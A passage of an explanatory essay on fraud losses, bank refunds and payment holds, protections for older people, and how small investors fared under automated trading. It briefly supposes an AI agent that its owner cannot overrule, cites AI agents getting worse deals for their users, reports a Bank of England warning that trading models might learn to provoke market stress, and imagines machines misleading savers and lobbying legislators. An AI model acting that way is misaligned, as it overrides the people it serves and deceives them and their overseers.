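The FBI reported $893 million in AI-related losses for 2025, which is 4.3% of the total. It labels a complaint "AI Related" when the complaint mentions artificial intelligence. The figure therefore misses victims who never realised that a machine had written to them, and it could include ordinary swindles that promised high returns from an "AI trading robot" that did not exist. Investment scams make up 71% of the AI-related losses, so swindles of this kind could inflate the figure a great deal. The FBI considers the missed cases important, and says many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI may be involved.

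Victims attributed only a little over $5 million, less than one dollar in every 4,000 lost, to calls that used a cloned voice to imitate a relative in distress. Even if the true figure were twenty times higher, these calls would account for about half of one percent of losses. They illustrate well what machines can do, but so far victims have lost much less to them than to slow-moving investment scams. The label for these calls was new in 2025, so there is no earlier year for comparison.

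In Britain, total losses have been much steadier. Criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in 2025, 4% more than the year before, according to Neopay's *UK Finance Fraud Report 2026* (2026). British prices and wages were rising at close to the same rate. But losses to *authorised push payment fraud*, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending the money, rose by 19% to £576.4 million, as Verafin's *Fraud remains a national security threat as criminals steal almost £1.3 billion* reports. Subtracting these losses from the total implies that losses to unauthorised fraud, such as the use of stolen cards, fell by about 6%.

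Banks seem to be getting better at stopping criminals who impersonate their customers, and criminals have responded by persuading customers to make the payments themselves. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, explains that controls for detecting unauthorised activity work less well when the real customer authorises the payment. The bank may check the customer's phone, password and face and find that they are all genuine.

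### Whether losses have outgrown incomes and payments

Reported American fraud losses grew faster than incomes between 2020 and 2025, rising from about $13 to $61 per resident, but they are still less than 0.1% of total personal income. If losses kept growing by 26% a year and incomes by 5%, losses would reach 1% of income in about 14 years. This only illustrates the growth rates, as fraud would probably meet much stronger resistance long before then.

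For payments, by contrast, Anderson and colleagues found in 2019 that the value of fraud had more than doubled in seven years but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments. This shows that defences can keep pace with a growing payment system. They may not keep pace with capable machines, though, as the period studied ended before language models could hold a convincing conversation.

Checks that add a few seconds at the checkout appear to have prevented a lot of card fraud in Australia. AusPayNet's *2025 Australian Payment Fraud Report* (2025) found that payments made without presenting the card were more than 12 times as prone to fraud when the seller was overseas. Australian sellers usually have to authenticate the customer more thoroughly, for example by requiring a code, while overseas sellers often don't. Overseas spending was only 3% of the total on Australian cards in 2024, but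 remote purchases from overseas sellers accounted for half of all card fraud. Other differences between the sellers may explain part of the gap, and some criminals may have switched to overseas sellers because Australian ones became harder to defraud.

None of these series measures the cost of defence, which is the main subject of premise 4. British banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, more than twice the amount criminals stole. This suggests that the banks' defences are valuable, but the figure doesn't show what they cost or how often they blocked honest customers. The American figures support the fear that attacks are becoming more costly, but they don't yet show that protection is taking up a growing part of people's lives.

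### Who pays when the customer was tricked

The harm these losses do to ordinary people depends on who bears them. In the United States, Regulation E limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 if she reports it within two days of discovering it. Herley notes that this protection applies even if she carelessly wrote her PIN on her card. But when a fraudster persuades her to make the transfer herself, she has authorised it and usually bears the loss.

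British banks must refund most victims of authorised fraud too. According to Payment Expert's *Payment firms shoulder fraud burden* (2026), this rule came into force in October 2024 and replaced voluntary standards under which a victim's chances of a refund depended heavily on her bank. When the scheme began, the sending and receiving banks split the cost of a refund equally, up to £85,000 per claim. They could refuse a customer who had been grossly negligent, unless she was vulnerable. The scheme does not cover cash, so it would not have helped David Hutton, who handed $15,000 to a courier.

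The rule works rather like compulsory insurance. Individuals in Britain lost £500.8 million to authorised fraud in 2025, an average of about £2,300 per case. If banks refunded all of it and recovered the cost from customers, it would come to about £9 per adult, which most people would hardly notice. Refunds therefore make fraud much easier to live with, even if they prevent none of it.

They should also prevent some fraud, because a bank that must pay for a successful scam has more reason to stop it. However, customers who expect a refund might take less care. Authorised fraud rose by 19% in the first full calendar year of the British scheme, but investment scams made up about two-thirds of that increase, and the prospect of a refund may also have encouraged more victims to report. The Payment Systems Regulator's *International Fraud Awareness Week* describes a survey of more than 1,500 British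 adults in which victims who got their money back felt more vigilant about fraud afterwards. The survey gives no support to the concern that refunds make people careless, but self-reported vigilance is weak evidence of behaviour.

The same survey suggests that fraud does harm that a refund doesn't repair. Half of the victims trusted other people less, and 32% had lost confidence in using new payment methods. If a victim stops buying from small traders online, both she and the traders lose out, and their losses may continue long after the bank refunds her.

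British banks think others should share the cost. In its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), UK Finance asks the government to make online marketplaces verify sellers and offer secure payments, with the strictest duties for the largest platforms. The banks would benefit, but their case is reasonable. Purchase scams, where the buyer pays for something that never arrives, made up 71% of authorised fraud cases, and a marketplace can check a seller once so that each customer doesn't have to. However, seller verification is another form of screening, and people without the required documents may be unable to sell second-hand goods.

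### Payments that banks hold and accounts they close

Since October 2024, British banks have also been allowed to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The delay gives the bank time to contact the customer and the customer time to check with family. It may be especially useful against scams that rely on persuasion, since a scammer may not be able to keep a victim panicked for three days.

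But banks will also delay honest payments. Suppose a bank handles a million payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its system flags 80 of the frauds and wrongly flags one honest payment in 200. The bank then holds about 5,000 honest payments to catch 80 fraudulent ones. At the average British loss of about £2,300, stopping those frauds saves about £186,000. The delays are worthwhile if they cost each affected honest customer less than £37 on average. Most of these customers may lose no money, but one who misses the deadline for buying a house could lose thousands of pounds.

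If the bank must pay half the cost of refunds, stopping the 80 frauds saves it £93,000, while its customers bear most of the harm from the delays. It therefore has a reason to delay too many payments. A bank that owes victims nothing has a reason to delay too few, since stopping the frauds saves it little and it loses business when delays anger customers. One remedy would be to make banks pay for the harm their delays cause to honest people, which would give them a reason to make the system more accurate as well as more cautious.

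A bank can also protect itself by closing the accounts of customers it considers likely victims. In another invented example, a customer has a one-in-twenty chance each year of losing £2,300 to a scam, and her bank would have to pay half the refund. The bank can then expect to lose about £58 a year on her. If it earns only £50 a year from her account, closing the account would save it money. She would then have trouble receiving wages or paying rent, even though nobody had stolen from her.

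Fraud totals would not include the 5,000 held payments or her closed account. To show such harms, regulators would have to publish how many honest payments banks hold, for how long, and how many customers lose their accounts on suspicion. Those numbers would be more useful for testing premise 4 than another year of loss figures.

### Older people as a partial preview

Hanson hoped that people could live among more capable machines much as retired people live among younger workers. The FBI's figures suggest that even this arrangement has become expensive for some of the retired:

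| Age | Complaints in 2025 | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $0.56 billion | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,100 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,700 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,600 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

Reported losses among people aged 60 and over rose by 59% in 2025. Everyone else's rose by about 12%, and older people accounted for two-thirds of the total increase. AI doesn't obviously explain the difference, since 4.5% of older people's losses were labeled as AI-related, almost the same share as for all ages.

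Older people usually have more savings, so a successful scam can take more from them. A 25-year-old with $5,000 in the bank cannot lose $38,500. The steady rise in losses with age therefore does not show that older people are easier to fool. Older Americans own a disproportionate share of the country's wealth, and they may lose no greater a fraction of what they own than younger adults do. But a retired person has less time to earn the money back.

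People aged 60 and over lost about $1.0 billion of the $2.1 billion taken in fake technical support scams. In these scams, a caller says that something is wrong with the victim's computer and offers to fix it. The victim can't tell whether this is true, because she doesn't understand the computer and the caller seems to. Most people could be in the same position if machines came to understand contracts, medicine and finance far better than people do.

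Fraud victims who look for help can be defrauded again. More than 2,500 older people reported scams in which a fake lawyer, official or recovery firm offered to get their stolen money back. They reported losing $540 million, though the FBI warns that this may include money lost in the original scam. A victim looking for an expert to trust is an especially valuable target for scammers, who could use AI agents that offer to recover money or check other agents in the same way.

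All these figures leave out people who never complained to the FBI. To adjust for them, researchers divide reported losses by the share of losses they think victims report. People aged 60 and over lost about $15 billion if they reported half of their losses, and $77 billion if they reported a tenth. People who lose a great deal are probably more likely to report it, so applying the rate for small losses to every case would exaggerate the total. If the share of losses that older people reported rose from 10% to 16%, that would explain roughly the whole 59% rise in reported losses, even if fraud had not increased.

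### Guardianship and its limits

When a court finds that someone cannot manage her own affairs, it can appoint a guardian to manage them for her. The guardian may control her bank account, decide which contracts she can enter, and in some cases decide where she lives. This can protect her very effectively against fraud, because a scammer who persuades her gains nothing if she cannot send the money.

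Guardianship is the most extreme defence against fraud short of imprisonment. Suppose a guardian charges $3,000 a year and prevents every fraud. If a successful scam would take $38,500, the fee is worth paying only if the ward would otherwise have at least about an 8% chance each year of falling for one. This leaves out the ward's loss of legal rights, which most people would consider far more important than the fee. A guardian can also steal from the ward more easily than a stranger could, so the court has to supervise him.

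Milder arrangements can give her much of the same protection. She could ask her daughter to approve any payment above $1,000, or ask the bank to hold large transfers for two days. The daughter will sometimes refuse a payment that her mother was right to make, but her mother can still buy groceries and can cancel the arrangement. An AI agent could do the daughter's job for someone who has no family nearby. But if its owner could not overrule it, the agent would in effect be a private guardian, with less court supervision.

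The comparison between older people and a future public fails in several ways. Most older people manage their affairs well, and the gap between a 75-year-old and a 40-year-old is tiny compared with the gap some people expect between humans and machines. Older people can vote, and often have relatives who care about them. Young people also expect to grow old themselves, whereas machines might not.

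Some of these differences make the comparison too pessimistic. Older people often had to learn online banking late in life, while children who grow up with AI agents may become better at choosing and controlling them. Banks could also design systems for a population where everyone sometimes needs help, so protection would carry less stigma and require fewer special arrangements.

The need for a guardian would still depend on how difficult a person's affairs are, as well as on her abilities. A woman who can run a household, manage a bank account and pay the rent might not cope if she had to negotiate every purchase with a capable machine. She could then need a guardian even though her abilities had not declined.

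## What happened to ordinary investors when machines took over trading

Anyone who buys shares already deals with machines far faster than any person. People on trading floors and at desks arranged most trades in financial markets until the 1990s and early 2000s, but computers now handle almost all of them. Keep The Future Human, like Kulveit and colleagues, warns that AI could make financial markets too fast and complex for people. Share trading has been too fast for people for years, so we can check what happened to those who could not keep up.

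### How fast traders profit from slower ones

An exchange keeps an *order book* for each share, which lists standing offers to buy or sell at stated prices. If the highest offer to buy a share is £10.00 and the lowest offer to sell is £10.02, the 2p gap is the *spread*. Someone who buys 100 shares and immediately sells them at these prices loses £2 to the firms whose offers she accepted. These firms, known as *market makers*, earn the spread by offering both to buy and to sell, but they risk having an out-of-date offer in the book when news arrives.

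Suppose share prices then jump in Chicago, and every professional can see that the London share is now worth £10.05. A market maker is still offering 1,000 shares at £10.02. It sends a message to cancel the offer, while five rivals send orders to buy. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a rival's order arrives first, the rival gains 3p a share, or £30, at the market maker's expense. Profit from being first to react to public news is called *latency arbitrage*.

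If all six firms are equally fast, the market maker loses five races in six, and races cost it an average of £25 each, counting the ones it wins. It has to recover that money from its other customers by widening the spread. If there is one race for every 50,000 shares it trades with them, it must charge an extra 0.05p a share, or 0.005% of the price.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of exchanges. When an exchange processes messages one by one, somebody wins the race even if all the firms see the news at the same instant with identical equipment. In the example, each firm can expect to make £5 a race. A firm that became slightly faster than the rest could expect £30, so each has good reason to buy a faster connection. Once they all have one, each is back to £5, minus the cost of the connection. *Evolution of Market Microstructure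 in the Age of AI* (2026), a research survey, calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which every firm must pay for speed and investors bear the cost through the spread.

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges hold *frequent batch auctions*, collecting orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then matching them all at a single price. The five rivals would have to outbid one another for the market maker's shares, which would push the price up to about £10.05 and leave almost no reward for speed. According to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), competition between fast traders had raised the speed needed to win the profits but had not removed them, yet the major exchanges still had not adopted batch auctions. A known fix can go unused for years if the firms that profit from the problem would lose money from the fix.

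### What the races cost

Researchers had trouble measuring latency arbitrage because failed attempts to buy or cancel don't change the order book, so ordinary market records show only the winners. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, solved this with the London Stock Exchange's message records, which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to obtain. The records contain about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015, covering the shares of 350 of Britain's largest listed companies.

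The researchers counted a race when at least two traders tried to act on the same offer, and one succeeded while another failed. At least one had to be trying to trade, not just to cancel. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second trader to have been reacting to the first. The researchers set this limit by adding the time the exchange took to report the first message, typically about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second), to the 29 microseconds in which the fastest traders could respond.

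There were an average of 537 races a day in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. The races took up 0.043 seconds of the day for a typical share but accounted for 22% of the value traded. Six firms won 82% of the races. Small random delays in the exchange's computers let the message that arrived second win in about 4% of races.

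The average race was worth about £2. Profits from the races equalled 0.0053% of the value of all other trading, or 53p on a £10,000 purchase. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races were worth about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion in share markets worldwide. The global figure ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how strictly they define a race, and it assumes that other countries' markets work like London's. They calculate that ending the races would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17%.

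They also conclude that the cost is too small for ordinary households saving for retirement to worry about. Suppose a saver has £10,000 in a fund that replaces a tenth of its holdings each year. The fund sells £1,000 of shares and buys £1,000 of others, so latency arbitrage costs her about 11p. If the fund charges 0.1% a year, she pays £10 in fees. A manager who traded £10 billion a year would lose £530,000, which explains why large investors complain about fast traders much more than small investors do.

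Slower professionals fared worse. The six leading firms accepted about 80% of the offers taken in races but had posted only 42% of them, which means much of their profit came from firms outside the top six. An unaided person who tried to earn the spread by posting offers all day would be in an even weaker position.

These figures may be out of date. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examines Chicago futures data in which separate transactions occur a few microseconds apart. It treats races as the leading explanation but cannot confirm this, because the exchange's public data leave out failed attempts. If the cost to investors had doubled since 2015, outsiders would struggle to find out.

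### What small investors pay

Small investors used to pay much more to trade than they do now. The Los Angeles Times' *More Fuel for the Buy-and-Hold Idea* describes a study of 78,000 American households from 1991 to early 1997. Buying and later selling $1,000 of shares cost them 3% in commissions and 1% in the spread, or $40 in total. For *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades* (2025), Schwarz, Barber and colleagues placed 85,000 orders through six brokerage accounts. Excluding commissions, buying and selling cost between 0.07% and 0.46% depending on the account, or 70 cents to $4.60 on $1,000 of shares.

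For a customer whose broker charges no commission, the total has therefore fallen by at least $35, of which $30 comes from the end of the commission. Automation explains only part of the fall in commissions. The United States abolished fixed commissions in 1975, long before computers took over trading, and the large broker Charles Schwab dropped its commission in 2019, according to a timeline by Schwarz and colleagues. Automation probably made it cheaper for brokers to process orders, but competition pushed them to pass on the savings.

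Rule changes also helped to narrow the spread. In 2001, American exchanges finished switching share prices from fractions of a dollar to cents. The smallest possible spread fell from a sixteenth of a dollar, or 6.25 cents, to one cent. On a $20 share, that reduced the minimum from 0.31% to 0.05% of the price without anyone trading faster.

Better evidence on automation itself comes from the New York Stock Exchange, which replaced manual price quotes with automatic ones in 2003. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld found that the resulting growth in computerised trading made shares cheaper to trade. However, Aquilina and colleagues report that most of the fall in trading costs occurred between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Over the next decade or so, firms went from measuring their lead in thousandths of a second to millionths, and small investors seem to have gained little from that.

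In April 2012, Canada's regulator accidentally created a test of what can happen when trading machines slow down. It began charging for every message, including cancellations, instead of only for trades. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, found that messages fell by about 30% and spreads rose by 9%. Small investors paid no more when they accepted an existing offer, but they earned less on offers they posted themselves. Market makers probably updated their prices less often to avoid the charge, and demanded wider spreads because their offers were more likely to be out of date.

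The charge came to only about $0.00022 a message, though traders did not know the amount in advance. A price per message, like the one Shahidi and colleagues expect websites to adopt, can evidently cut machine traffic. But the Canadian charge also discouraged machines that were useful to other people, and it did not make small investors better off.

Some small traders lose money to high-speed traders. Marketplace (2012) reports a study in which small traders lost an average of $5.05 a trade in futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The standard small contract then covered more than $50,000 of shares, so the loss on a one-contract trade was about 0.01% or less. Most people saving for retirement never trade these contracts.

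### Why machines want small investors' business

In the United States, brokers usually send small orders to *wholesalers*, trading firms that fill them away from the exchanges. A 2021 study by Adams and colleagues found that small investors got better prices from wholesalers than similar orders got on exchanges, according to a summary reproduced by The Evidence-Based Investor. The main reason was that small investors rarely know anything the market doesn't. A hedge fund selling shares may know of bad news, but someone selling to pay for a new kitchen is much less likely to, so a wholesaler can offer that person a better price.

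In this market, therefore, customers get a better price if they can be identified as poorly informed. That is unusual, since a garage that recognises a customer who knows nothing about cars may well charge her more. The dentist is safe because he sells a standard product with a public price. However little he knows about the company, he can see that the wholesaler paid him roughly what everyone else was getting.

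An ordinary investor cannot easily see whether he could have done slightly better. Schwarz and colleagues found that wholesalers consistently gave different brokers different prices for identical trades. In *Who Is Minding the Store?*, Huang, Jorion and colleagues (2024) used 150,000 real trades to study how brokers choose between wholesalers. Sending orders to the wholesalers with the best past results would have reduced costs by 34%, yet most brokers hardly changed where they sent orders. When a new wholesaler entered the market, competition led the existing ones to cut customers' costs by 14%.

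Like the employees in Anthropic's market whose AI agents got them worse deals, a broker's customers are unlikely to notice such differences. Researchers needed tens of thousands of trades to measure them. The harm is limited mostly because the gap between the best and worst brokerage account is only $3.90 on $1,000. If brokers could hide a gap of 20%, customers who didn't notice it would lose far more money.

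### Taking part without competing

Small investors lost the most by trying to beat the market, and these losses began before machines took over trading. Barber and Odean (2000), in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, examined 66,465 American households from 1991 to 1996. Those who traded most earned 11.4% a year, while the market returned 17.9%. Over six years, $10,000 would have grown to about $19,100 at the heavy traders' rate and $26,900 at the market's. Barber and Odean suggest that people traded so much because they were overconfident. Lower charges do not remove overconfidence, and Swedroe warns investors not to trade more just because trading is cheaper.

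An *index fund* lets people invest without competing against other traders. It holds the shares in a market index in proportion to each company's market value, so its investors get roughly the market's return minus a small fee. Other traders, most of them now using machines, set the prices at which the fund buys.

Delegating to an index fund requires much less trust than delegating to the AI agents that might one day run people's affairs. The fund's manager follows a published list, and anyone can compare the fund's return with the index's at the end of the year. If the fund returned 5% and the index returned 7%, a saver knows something is wrong even if she understands nothing about finance. Cotra's young heir had no such figure to judge his managers by.

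### The crash of 2010 and its repair

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply within minutes. The Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day at its lowest point, but it recovered much of the loss within about half an hour. A few shares briefly traded for a cent. According to Chicago Booth's *How to Calculate How Much High-Frequency Trading Costs Investors*, many people blamed high-frequency trading.

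The official American inquiry found a more complicated cause. Traders were already nervous when an investment firm used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of share futures. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume and ignored price. Fast traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which increased the volume, so the program sold faster. As prices fell, many market makers stopped trading or posted only token offers. Futures stopped falling after the Chicago exchange's system paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return.

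A saver who held an index fund through that afternoon lost very little. Someone with a standing instruction to sell her $40 share if it fell below $35 might have sold it for far less, because such instructions often accept whatever price is available. Exchanges later cancelled only trades at least 60% away from the price before the crash, so a person who had sold at half price got nothing back.

Regulators soon introduced automatic pauses for individual shares that moved too far in five minutes, and later banned trades outside a price band that follows the recent average. These measures caused problems on 24 August 2015, when they triggered more than a thousand halts. Many were in exchange-traded funds, which small investors buy for their simplicity. An investor who needed to sell that morning might have had to wait because of a rule meant to protect her. Like the banks' 72-hour hold on suspicious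 payments, a trading halt is useful only when the delay does less harm than a hasty mistake would.

In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish and colleagues argued that batch auctions would also make small crashes less likely, because the design of continuous markets rests on the false assumption that computers are infinitely fast. Pauses and batch auctions work best against programs that are simply too fast, but speed is not the only danger. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. It also warned that firms relying on similar models might all sell at once. The committee did not report that either had happened. A model that profits from a crash might also learn to trade just inside the price bands.

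### Why the market stayed usable

Several things besides the machines helped keep this market usable. Regulators can punish a trading firm and, as the London study showed, force an exchange to hand over every message. One share in a company is the same as another, so buyers don't need to inspect it. Brokers, wholesalers and funds compete for customers. Public prices let people see roughly what their shares are worth, though small differences in cost are hard to spot.

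Personal relationships have almost none of these protections. A lonely man who chats with a charming stranger for three months has no equivalent of a published price or a standard product to judge the stranger against. He can get competing advice from friends, but a skilled manipulator will try to separate him from them. A regulator could watch for manipulation only by reading private messages. There is also no trade to cancel afterwards, and although a court might return his money, it could not return the time he spent.

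Politics has enforceable rules for counting votes, and voters can choose among parties and newspapers, but they have no good measure of what a government has given them. A government may take years to show results, and nobody can observe what its opponents would have done. Voters also have nothing like an index fund. If persuasive machines changed most people's views, a citizen who ignored politics and accepted the majority's choice would still live under the government the majority chose.

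Contracts that people sign only once or twice in their lives fall in between. A woman choosing a care home for her father can sue if it breaks the contract, and several homes may compete for him. But each home is different, and she may not learn for months whether the care is good. Lawmakers could make her position more like a shareholder's by requiring standard contracts and published inspection results. Laws can therefore create some of the conditions that make a market usable, at least where people agree on what to measure.

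Trading programs are weak evidence about generally capable machines because they do so little. The programs in the London races only sent and cancelled orders. A more capable machine might also telephone savers, write misleading advertisements, persuade legislators to weaken the rules, and design investments just different enough from the standard ones that nobody could compare them.

Fraudsters already get around the market's protections by persuading people to take their money out of the market. Americans reported losing $8.6 billion to investment fraud in 2025, more than the $5 billion that Aquilina and colleagues estimate for a year of latency arbitrage in share markets worldwide. The two figures measure different things in different years, but a saver in an index fund has more to fear from someone who talks her into selling it than from a machine that trades microseconds ahead of her.
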